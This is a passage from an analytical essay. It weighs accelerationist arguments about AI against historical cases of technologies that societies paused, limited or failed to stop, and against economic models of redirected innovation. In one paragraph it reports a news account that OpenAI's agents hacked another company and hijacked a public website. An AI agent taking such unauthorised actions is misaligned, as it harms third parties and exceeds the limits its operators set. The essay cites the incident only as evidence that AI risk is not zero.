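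Cowen is closest to Andreessen. Both expect AI to do more good than harm, distrust central planning, and want the United States to stay ahead of China. They differ most over safety. In the a16z essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" and compared the people who worry about it to an apocalyptic cult. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) thinks the danger is remote but supports work on alignment. His view that nobody can foresee the results of AI is also hard to reconcile with e/acc, which makes a forecast based on thermodynamics.

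### Whether anyone can stop AI

Accelerationists often treat three claims as one: that nobody can stop AI, that its results will be good, and that delay causes deaths. None of these implies the others. For example, nobody can stop an earthquake, but earthquakes are harmful, and a government could easily stop a vaccine that would save thousands of people.

Andreessen argues that nobody can stop AI because it consists of mathematics and code, which anyone can learn from free courses and open-source programs. He thinks preventing its spread would require a world government that monitored every computer, and that this would destroy the society it was meant to protect. He is probably right about models that people have already downloaded. But the next frontier model also needs a huge data centre, which inspectors could look for without monitoring everyone's computers.

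Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize make the narrower claim that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it. Drago objects that no counterexample could count against this rule, because whenever people give up a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that its advantages were not decisive. This is a fair criticism of how they treat past cases. But they have committed themselves in advance on AI, so their view would be wrong if governments prevented full automation for a long time.

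Accelerationists who argue that delaying AI would cause deaths must accept that people can delay it, so they cannot dismiss a proposed slowdown as both deadly and futile. They can still consistently believe that AI will arrive eventually and that a law could postpone it by five years.

### Whether the results will be good

The e/acc case rests on inferring what people ought to do from what the universe tends to do. A reader of the original post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the inference a naturalistic fallacy. The critic adds that e/acc supporters answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. With that answer, supporters stop arguing that the results are good and argue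 only that nobody can stop them.

The physics doesn't support a faster pace either. Thermodynamics gives the direction of a change but not its speed, and accelerationists want to alter the speed. For example, thermodynamics predicts that a diamond at room temperature will turn into graphite, but this happens too slowly to notice.

Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument from evolution. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more, and infer that regulators who suppress variety slow progress. The argument works well when failures are contained. If ten bakeries each try a different recipe, for example, nine can fail and the town still gets better bread. But it works less well when one failed experiment could harm everybody, because selection can improve a population only if the population survives.

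Andreessen relies mainly on history. He lists problems that technology solved, such as darkness and cold, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. This is good evidence that most inventions have benefited far more people than their owners, but it doesn't measure how much harm a new invention might do. After most past inventions, people could also still earn money by working, which is how they could afford the products.

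Accelerationists disagree about whether this will continue. Andreessen expects AI to raise wages because it makes workers more productive. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, whom Drago quotes, put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within a century. He argues that AI able to do every job would compete with workers instead of helping them. If an AI can do a firm's accounts for a dollar a day, the firm won't pay a bookkeeper much more.

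Barnett still favours automation. He and his co-founders expect it to bring enormous wealth and medical cures, and think people without wages could live on government payments, investments or charity. Drago replies that states funded by oil, which do not depend on their citizens' work, have often neglected those citizens. Even by Mechanize's own account, technology alone will not produce the good outcome it expects, because that also depends on collective decisions about who owns the machines and how governments tax them.

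### Counting the cost of delay

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually end all of these deaths, and a one-year delay in AI pushed that back by a full year, about 60 million more people would die.

But extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. Let *f* be the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent, and *r* the amount by which a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction. Delay then saves lives on balance if

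*r* × 8 billion > *f* × 60 million,

which means that *r* has to be greater than 0.75 per cent of *f*.

| Share of deaths AI would eventually prevent | Lives lost through a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk that would make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| 50 per cent | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| 10 per cent | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |

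The comparison depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, and the total risk only sets an upper limit on that reduction. On Scott Alexander's estimate of 33 per cent, a year's wait would have to lower the risk to 32.25 per cent to be justified, even if AI would abolish death. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, even a year's wait that removed all of it would save only 8 million expected lives, and would not be worth it if AI could prevent more than about 13 per cent of deaths.

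Andreessen in effect sets *r* at zero because he thinks AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a program can do harm its owners did not want without being alive. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked another company and hijacked a public website. Such incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they are a good reason not to treat the risk as zero.

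Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks that *r* could be large. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he argued that another year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment. If the companies spent the year on other things, people would die waiting for cures and the risk would not fall. If a more reckless developer used the year to catch up, the risk could rise. Waiting also prolongs any other danger that AI would remove, as Cowen hopes it might. If pandemics and nuclear war carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year and AI could end it, a year's delay would add another 8 million expected deaths.

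On the other side, slowing frontier AI by a year need not slow medicine by a year. Researchers could keep using existing models to design drugs, and patients would have to wait for clinical trials either way. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, goes further and argues for pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI advances, on the ground that slower, smoother progress is faster in the end. This could well be true if a rushed system caused a disaster and governments responded with a ten-year ban. A one-year wait that prevented the disaster would then bring cures forward by nine years.

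Counting deaths also gives each one equal weight. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would kill children too. If an ordinary death takes away 15 years of life on average and extinction would take away 45 years per person, a year's delay needs to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.25 percentage points to be worthwhile, even if AI would prevent every ordinary death. This correction no longer applies if AI could stop ageing, because an 80-year-old would then have as much to lose as a child.

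The answer can change even more depending on who is counted. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if humanity could settle other galaxies, every second of delay gives up a vast number of possible lives. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, because the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of that future while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

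That result depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist. In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted only people alive now and reached a conclusion much closer to the accelerationists' view. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine. On many of his assumptions, they should accept even a high risk of catastrophe. But he found that the best course was often to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully, so even this calculation does not support the claim that any slowdown leads to more deaths.

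Cowen's agnosticism would rule out all of these sums, because it leaves nobody able to put reliable numbers on *f* or *r*.

### Why recruit people for the inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues end their essay by asking whether the reader wants to "help accelerate the inevitable", and mention that they are hiring software engineers. Drago thinks anyone who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. He compares Barnett and colleagues to Karl Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and to Calvin, who believed in predestination but preached constantly to convert people.

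This conclusion is too hasty. Everybody dies eventually, but doctors still have good reason to postpone death. Calvin could have replied that God had ordained the preaching along with the conversions. The Mechanize founders have a similar reply, since they think full automation is certain to arrive but its date is not fixed. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten it themselves or wait for others to start it. If they are right about the cures, an earlier date would be very valuable. An engineer who brought the end of all deaths forward by one hour would save nearly 7,000 people.

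Barnett and colleagues can recruit engineers to speed up automation without contradicting themselves, but they have to concede that people have more choice than the title of their essay, "The future of AI is already written", suggests. If an engineer can bring automation forward by an hour by taking the job, it will come an hour later if she turns the job down. A thousand engineers, or a legislature, could presumably delay it by much more. Barnett and colleagues might answer that somebody else would take her place. But then she wouldn't speed up automation by joining either, so she would have no reason to take the job for that purpose.

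Drago says that few researchers advance the frontier, and cites one who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which then reportedly added $500 million. If such people are as scarce and hard to replace as these offers suggest, their decisions could affect the timing of AI, at least until AI systems can do the same research.

The choice of who develops the technology first raises a similar problem. It matters to the public only if different companies or countries would build different systems or use them differently. The technology's form would then depend on who developed it first, which is hard to reconcile with the Mechanize view that humanity will develop it in "roughly the same way" whatever anyone chooses. If it makes no difference who is first, Mechanize still has a commercial reason to try to be, but nobody else has a reason to help.

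Andreessen's argument has a similar problem. He defines accelerationism as the deliberate propulsion of technology to ensure that Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" comes true. If people have to work to make the law come true, it is a goal, and they could choose a different one.

### Inevitability as a political story

Drago suspects that Mechanize calls its future inevitable partly because this helps it recruit. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that talk of inevitability also affects policy, by persuading officials that some options are not worth considering. They compared Andreessen's manifesto with one text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, and another by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with present harms and wants affected communities to take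 part in research.

They found that each text presents the future as settled unless society adopts that text's remedy, whether that is a global "off switch" for AI, free markets or community-led research. They think this crowds out more modest policies, such as monitoring AI systems in use and changing the rules as problems appear.

Three texts can show how prominent writers argue, but not how their arguments affect legislation. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. They also apply the word "deterministic" too broadly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts disaster unless governments act, which leaves officials a choice and gives them a reason to act. Of the two, only Barnett and colleagues imply that officials have no choice, because they predict that action will fail, which gives governments a reason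 not to bother.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they drew up different plans for it. This suggests that officials who believe AI is inevitable may stop asking whether to adopt it but still debate how to do so. Bareis and Katzenbach think the belief can also reinforce itself, because governments want returns on their investments in AI and have to deliver the results they promised.

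The documents cannot show whether governments invested because they thought AI was inevitable or called it inevitable to justify the investment. Researchers could test part of this question by giving some officials an article that describes AI as unstoppable and others an article about limits that worked, then asking both groups which policies they would consider.

The September 2026 call for a slowdown shows that even the heads of AI companies could still consider one after years of talk about inevitability. President Trump rejected the call. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins". That is an argument about competing with a rival, and Trump could hold it without believing that history has a fixed direction.

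## Technologies that societies refused, limited or failed to stop

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize concede that Americans nearly ended nuclear power in their country and that the world has so far stopped human cloning. They argue that a society can hold back a technology if something else does the same job about as well and as cheaply, as coal and gas do in place of nuclear power. It can also hold one back for a while if the advantages would take decades to arrive, which they think is true of cloning. But they say attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it quickly gives its users an overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides, and they put AI in this group.

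The rule is about giving up a technology altogether. It allows for delay and regulation, so a ban that lasted forty years and then collapsed would support it.

Barnett and colleagues support the rule with four failures: nuclear weapons, strong encryption, the printing press and British industrial machinery. The last two are weaker examples. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers to control what people read, not to abolish the press, and Protestantism never gained more than a few followers in Spain and Portugal. Britain banned the export of machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. But British mills were using the machines at full speed, and foreigners could see how much money they made. The ban is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the leading country also holds back.

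### A pause that biologists kept

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg learned to join DNA from different species, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. Some of the DNA he used came from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories that also lives in the human gut, and Berg put further work on hold. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg and other leading scientists published a letter in July 1974 asking biologists everywhere to pause such research until they could assess the danger. Everyone observed the moratorium, which was the first voluntary one in the history of science.

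Some people had reasons to break the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Francis Black of Yale complained at a 1973 meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought scientists should accept some risk. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, four months into the pause, so someone already thought they could make money.

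The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most of them agreed to resume work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, issued these rules in July 1976. The riskiest experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some also required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws but passed none. However, the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money from anyone who ignored the rules.

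Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that officials relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA experiments as evidence of safety accumulated, and that twenty years after the Asilomar conference most of these experiments were unregulated. Both had helped organise the conference, so they were likely to view it favourably. But by then biologists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

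Biologists delayed this technology but never gave it up, so the case is compatible with Barnett and colleagues' rule. The delay also suited the way biologists compete, because they earn credit by publishing. A secret experiment was worth little to them, and publishing it would have revealed what they had done.

Unlike scientists competing to publish, states competing for weapons can benefit from work they keep secret. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

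### Thirty years without a human clone

Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. A few fertility doctors soon announced that they would use cloning to produce children for infertile couples. Britain and many other countries passed laws against human cloning. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law banning it. Nobody has shown that a human clone exists.

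Part of the reason nobody has cloned a person was the danger to the child. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. But Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two macaques, so biology is probably no longer the whole explanation.

Barnett and colleagues call cloning a genuine counterexample, but they think one generation is too short a test. They are right that governments have little reason to cheat. A state that cloned its best physicist would get a baby who would need about 25 years of care and schooling and might not become a physicist. Couples who want a child can also use IVF or a donor. Cloning is therefore weak evidence about any technology that would bring quick benefits.

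This sort of restraint may be fragile. In a related case, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Nearly all his colleagues upheld the norm against such editing, which he broke with a small team. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but only after the twins were born.

### Nuclear power and the bomb

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and have since imported much of their electricity, some of it from French nuclear plants. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut the last one in 2023. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the research group AI Impacts estimates that restraint on nuclear power has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year,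 and that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build.

Those totals exaggerate the temptation. When a nuclear plant replaces a coal plant, much of the benefit goes to people who breathe cleaner air, and the power company cannot charge them for it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Nuclear power also complicates the argument about substitutes. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity lowered the cost of a new plant by the same fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer designs, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. If AI Impacts is right, coal and gas remained good substitutes partly because people had restrained nuclear power. Restraining a technology can make its substitutes more competitive,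 but Barnett and colleagues write as if a society either has a substitute or lacks one.

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than anything that could replace them, as the true test. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. Sweden ended its programme before it had a bomb, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built.

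Several things limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states promised not to build them and agreed to let inspectors into their nuclear plants. Making the explosive material takes large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide. The United States also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan not to build weapons. The treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

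A defender of the rule could say, largely correctly, that South Korea and West Germany had a substitute because American forces protected them. But the United States provided that protection partly to keep its allies from building their own bombs. If a promise of protection counts as a substitute, governments can sometimes create substitutes even for a technology that no other technology can match.

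None of this prevented the bomb. The United States built it in wartime because it feared that Germany would build one first, and no later agreement has eliminated nuclear weapons. In that respect, nuclear weapons support Barnett and colleagues. They count against the rule only if it means that every country able to build such a weapon will do so.

### Software that the government could not hold back

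Strong encryption fits the rule better than any other case here. During the Cold War the United States classified encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could generally export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 a Berkeley graduate student using about 250 computers found such a key in three and a half hours. Banks and software companies wanted stronger encryption, and American firms feared that foreign customers would buy it elsewhere.

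In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let anyone encrypt email so well that governments could not easily read it. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the matter without charging him, although Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's code as a book that readers abroad could scan, because the export rules did not cover printed books.

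In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Hardly anyone wanted one. By January 2000 the government had lifted most of its limits on encryption exports.

The limits on encryption collapsed within a decade, while the limits on nuclear weapons have lasted for more than fifty years, even though nuclear weapons would give a country a much greater advantage. A better explanation than the size of the advantage is that thousands of programmers could write encryption software, anyone could copy it for free, and nobody could see who was using it, whereas a country that wants nuclear weapons needs a uranium plant or a reactor.

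### Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production of the main CFCs. They later agreed to end it.

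Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join meant losing customers. Rich members paid poorer ones to change their factories. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so there were fairly few producers to persuade or inspect. Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they found more of one banned CFC in the air than legal sources could explain. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

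Barnett and colleagues do not discuss CFCs, but they could fairly cite CFCs as a case in which good substitutes existed, although for many uses nobody was selling a good one when governments signed the protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, had shelved its search for replacements in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when limits seemed to be coming. Companies developed replacements because they expected to lose the right to sell CFCs. Some of the replacements turned out to warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

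A ban may not always produce a substitute. A refrigerator needs a nontoxic fluid that boils at the right temperature, and chemists had a fair idea of where to look for one.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is a technology that people are trying to refuse before anyone has built it. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the mirror-image molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might have little effect on it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had once hoped to create mirror organisms, warned of these dangers in the journal *Science* and urged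 that nobody create one.

*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) contrasts the case of mirror bacteria with that of nuclear weapons. Governments began to discuss controlling atomic energy at the United Nations in January 1946, after the United States had bombed two cities. A mirror bacterium is probably more than ten years away, though Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort costing between $500 million and $1 billion might produce one sooner. The bacterium would also offer little benefit, because its main use would be to make mirror molecules, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) suggests that ordinary chemical methods could make enough of them.

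Several bodies have acted on the warning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends "red lines" and a global forum to define them. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports, with some disappointment, that Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

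The United States went further in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers whose federally funded work enters a prohibited area must stop and report it within 24 hours, and those who fail to report it can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures but does not compel them, because stopping privately funded work would require a new law. It also does not restrict most purely computational research.

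As of October 2026, there was no binding global ban on creating mirror life, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Scientists disagree about how early to stop the research, because the techniques that produce useful mirror molecules also bring them closer to making a mirror bacterium. Some would stop before anyone builds a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

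The disagreement matters because it is hard to tell who is working towards mirror life. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria. Four months later, the WHO wrote that scientists had begun early work towards them. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a report by the research organisation RAND, mentions laboratories that say they aim to build a mirror cell. It warns that some people may continue because they reject the evidence of danger, trust their own safeguards or want a weapon. It also says there will probably be few reliable warning signs before the first success.

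Barnett and colleagues' rule predicts that a technology with few benefits and a good substitute is easy to give up, so it will not count against them if people refrain from creating mirror life. A failure to refrain would be much more informative, because it would suggest that people cannot reliably refuse even a technology that is very dangerous and almost useless.

### The cases compared

| Technology | Incentive | Substitutes | Possible suppliers | Visibility of violations | Duration of restraint |
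|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Strong for scientists, slower for industry | Few | Biology laboratories, mostly with public money | High, if they published | Seven-month pause, then years of rules |
| Human cloning | Weak | IVF and donors | Many skilled laboratories | Low until someone announces a birth | About 30 years |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, with benefits spread widely | Coal, gas, imports | A few large companies | Very high | Decades, in some countries |
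| Nuclear weapons | Very strong | Protection by an ally | A few dozen states | Fairly high | More than 50 years of limited spread |
| Strong encryption | Strong | Weak encryption, which is a poor one | Thousands of programmers | Very low | Mostly over by 2000 |
| CFCs | Moderate | New chemicals, some of them developed under pressure | A few large companies | High | Since 1987 |
| Mirror life | Weak | Chemical synthesis | Very few laboratories at present | Uncertain | Since late 2024 |

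Seven cases cannot prove a general law, but they suggest that Barnett and colleagues' rule leaves out two important factors, the number of suppliers and the chance of catching a violator. Restraint lasted where the incentive was weak, as with cloning, and also where it was very strong but violations were hard to hide, as with nuclear weapons.

The table also omits social norms, which AI Impacts considers a strong influence. A drug company that had secretly infected volunteers with covid to test its vaccine sooner would have risked a fine, its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence. But norms can weaken quickly. For decades, climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold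 within two years.

### Whether the evidence could prove either side wrong

Drago objected that the rule's defenders can call any abandoned technology unimportant afterwards. We can avoid this circular reasoning by judging a technology's importance by what people believed before they knew the outcome.

Barnett and colleagues pass this test on cloning. Their argument that clones would take decades to be useful does not depend on whether anyone bans cloning, because children grow up slowly. Their view of nuclear power depends partly on the outcome, since restraint helped to keep nuclear plants expensive. The objection is strongest on timing, because they dismiss thirty years without a clone as too short but set no date by which they would concede that they were wrong.

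Nuclear weapons are the best independent test of the rule because governments already thought them decisive in the 1950s and 1960s. Sweden, Canada and Japan are counterexamples if the rule means that every country able to build a decisive technology will build it. Barnett and colleagues can fairly rely on the narrower claim that somebody will build it, which none of the seven cases refutes. There is no clear example of several great powers all refusing a technology they considered decisive and feasible.

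People who think restraint is common face a different problem in how they choose their cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone held back from a valuable technology because it would harm others. Like a list of double inventions, such a collection leaves out the cases that went the other way. The evidence is also thin. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It names CFCs, airships and others as plausible cases that the group has not yet studied.

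Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, many of which he says need much more analysis. Some of the cases he has published do not show restraint in any useful sense. People wove cloth for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas suggests that American drivers abandoned electric cars because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, but no obvious target would have required a bomb that large.

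English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries, even though the mills were profitable, because they expected legal trouble. Many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed the mills.

Maas also argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that historians undercount restraint, because cancelled projects leave only a few papers in an archive and are less well remembered than the weapons that governments built. People who find those papers may also assume that the project could never have worked. He is probably right, but nobody knows how many such projects there were, so we cannot tell whether this error is larger or smaller than the error from collecting only successes.

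A ban's survival for a few decades is also weak evidence that it is permanent. A ban with a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year has a 55 per cent chance of surviving for 30 years but less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving for 200. Thirty years without a human clone is therefore quite likely even under a ban that will eventually fail. Such a ban would last about 50 years on average, which might be long enough for someone who wants time to make a technology safe.

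### Frontier AI beside these cases

Frontier AI has most in common with nuclear weapons. Governments believe it could give them a decisive advantage, and building it takes scarce equipment that only a few companies and countries can supply. Unlike nuclear weapons, though, every improvement in AI is something a company can sell. Inspectors would also find violations of limits on AI harder to recognise. They can identify a half-built reactor by looking at it, but as AI Impacts points out, a data centre training an AI may be difficult to tell from one updating a search engine.

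Once a company publishes a trained AI model, people can copy the file for free and run it in private, as they can with encryption software. A government that wants to limit a model therefore has to act before its release.

AI resembles recombinant DNA mainly in that some of the leading builders in both fields asked for a pause. But Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of publicly funded experiments, whereas AI companies would give up income they need to pay for their data centres. Maas thinks past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features weaker or absent in AI. Mirror life has the first feature, and human cloning has the third.

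Like CFCs, AI has a few large producers who might accept a limit if it also bound their competitors. An older or more specialised model would be an adequate substitute for the newest one for many customers, as a new refrigerant was for refrigerator owners, but not for a government that wants the best military planner in the world.

Limits on building nuclear power plants slowed the improvement of the technology. AI Impacts is unsure whether limits on AI would have the same effect, since a company might build a dangerous system after very little public use of its earlier ones. AI companies can also expect to collect more of the value they create than nuclear plant owners can, so they have more reason to resist such limits.

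How much a society needs to limit a technology depends on how the danger grows as more of it is built. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces roughly half as much nuclear waste, but a single escaped mirror-life organism might cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts thinks a single powerful AI system might also endanger the whole world. If so, limiting powerful AI as successfully as nuclear weapons, which nine countries have built and kept, would not be nearly enough.

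## Changing the direction of innovation

The prospect of limits on CFCs was enough to make DuPont's chemists resume their search for replacements, and no government told them which molecules to try. People kept buying refrigerators, which now used different chemicals. A society that can't persuade people to give up a technology may still be able to change which version they get.

According to the economic theory of directed technical change, inventors work on whatever they expect to pay best, so a government that changes prices or the size of a market also changes what people invent. For example, the economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that if wages rise relative to the cost of machinery, inventors will look for ways to save labour.

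### A model of clean and dirty research

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied the idea to climate change. In its model, each scientist chooses between improving "dirty" machines, such as coal plants, and "clean" ones, such as solar panels. Energy from the less developed technology is scarcer, so it sells at a higher price, which attracts scientists. The more developed technology has a larger market, which also attracts them, because a better part for coal plants earns more when thousands of plants can use it. If customers can easily switch between the two kinds of energy, the larger market matters more than the higher price. Scientists then keep improving coal plants, coal power gets cheaper, and its market grows further. In the model, this lock-in ends in environmental disaster unless a government intervenes.

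A later review, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for the scientists' choice. If they are equally likely to succeed in both fields, and labour earns half of the income from producing energy, a typical case is

R = (1 + q) × (1 + t)³ × C/D.

R is the expected profit from clean research divided by the expected profit from dirty research, so scientists choose clean research when R is above 1. C and D are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, q is a subsidy for clean research, and t is a tax on dirty energy. The exponent 3 is the elasticity of substitution, which means that a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of clean energy raises its use by about 3 per cent relative to dirty energy. Published estimates of this elasticity are between 2 and 3 for energy as a whole and above 3 for electricity.

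Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. Without a policy, R is 0.5 and every scientist works on dirty machines. A subsidy that more than doubles the profit from clean research would make them switch, and so would a tax on dirty energy of just over 26 per cent. If clean technology then improves by 10 per cent a year while dirty technology does not improve, it catches up in a little over seven years. After that the government can withdraw the subsidy or tax, because clean research will be more profitable even without it.

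If the government waits five years while dirty technology improves by 10 per cent a year, clean technology will be only 31 per cent as productive as dirty. The subsidy then has to more than triple the profit from clean research, and catching up takes over twelve years. The economy also grows slowly during those years, because scientists are working on the less productive technology.

A temporary policy is enough only if customers switch readily between clean and dirty energy, which with the values above means an elasticity greater than 2. If the elasticity is between 1 and 2, better clean technology makes the economy richer, and demand for dirty energy then grows so much that the government has to keep its policy permanently. If it is below 1, the two kinds of energy are complements, like cars and tyres, and the only way to avoid disaster is to stop economic growth.

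Acemoglu and colleagues recommend both a carbon tax and a research subsidy. The tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do now. The subsidy compensates inventors, because someone who invents a better solar panel earns nothing from the later inventors who build on it. A tax alone could solve both problems only if it were much higher than the damage from pollution justifies.

### Whether inventors respond

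In the 1960s, when energy was cheap, manufacturers made air conditioners cheaper to buy but not more efficient. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, they made air conditioners that used less electricity. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous review many studies of this kind and find that inventors usually respond quickly, and that much of the effect appears within five years.

It is hard to be sure that prices caused the inventions, since an economic boom could raise both. A study of carmakers, which both reviewers helped to write, addressed this problem by comparing companies that faced different fuel prices because they sold in different countries. When a company's customers paid 10 per cent more for fuel, it applied for about 10 per cent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen engines, and about 5 per cent fewer on combustion engines. Another study used the European Union's carbon market, which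 began in 2005 and covers only plants above a certain size, such as glassworks that can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Companies with plants in the scheme applied for 30 per cent more low-carbon patents than similar companies outside it.

These studies are good evidence that policy changes what companies research, but weaker evidence that it changes what people use, because many patents never lead to a product. Solar power is a more useful test, since we can measure its price and how much electricity it generates.

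### Solar power as a redirected path

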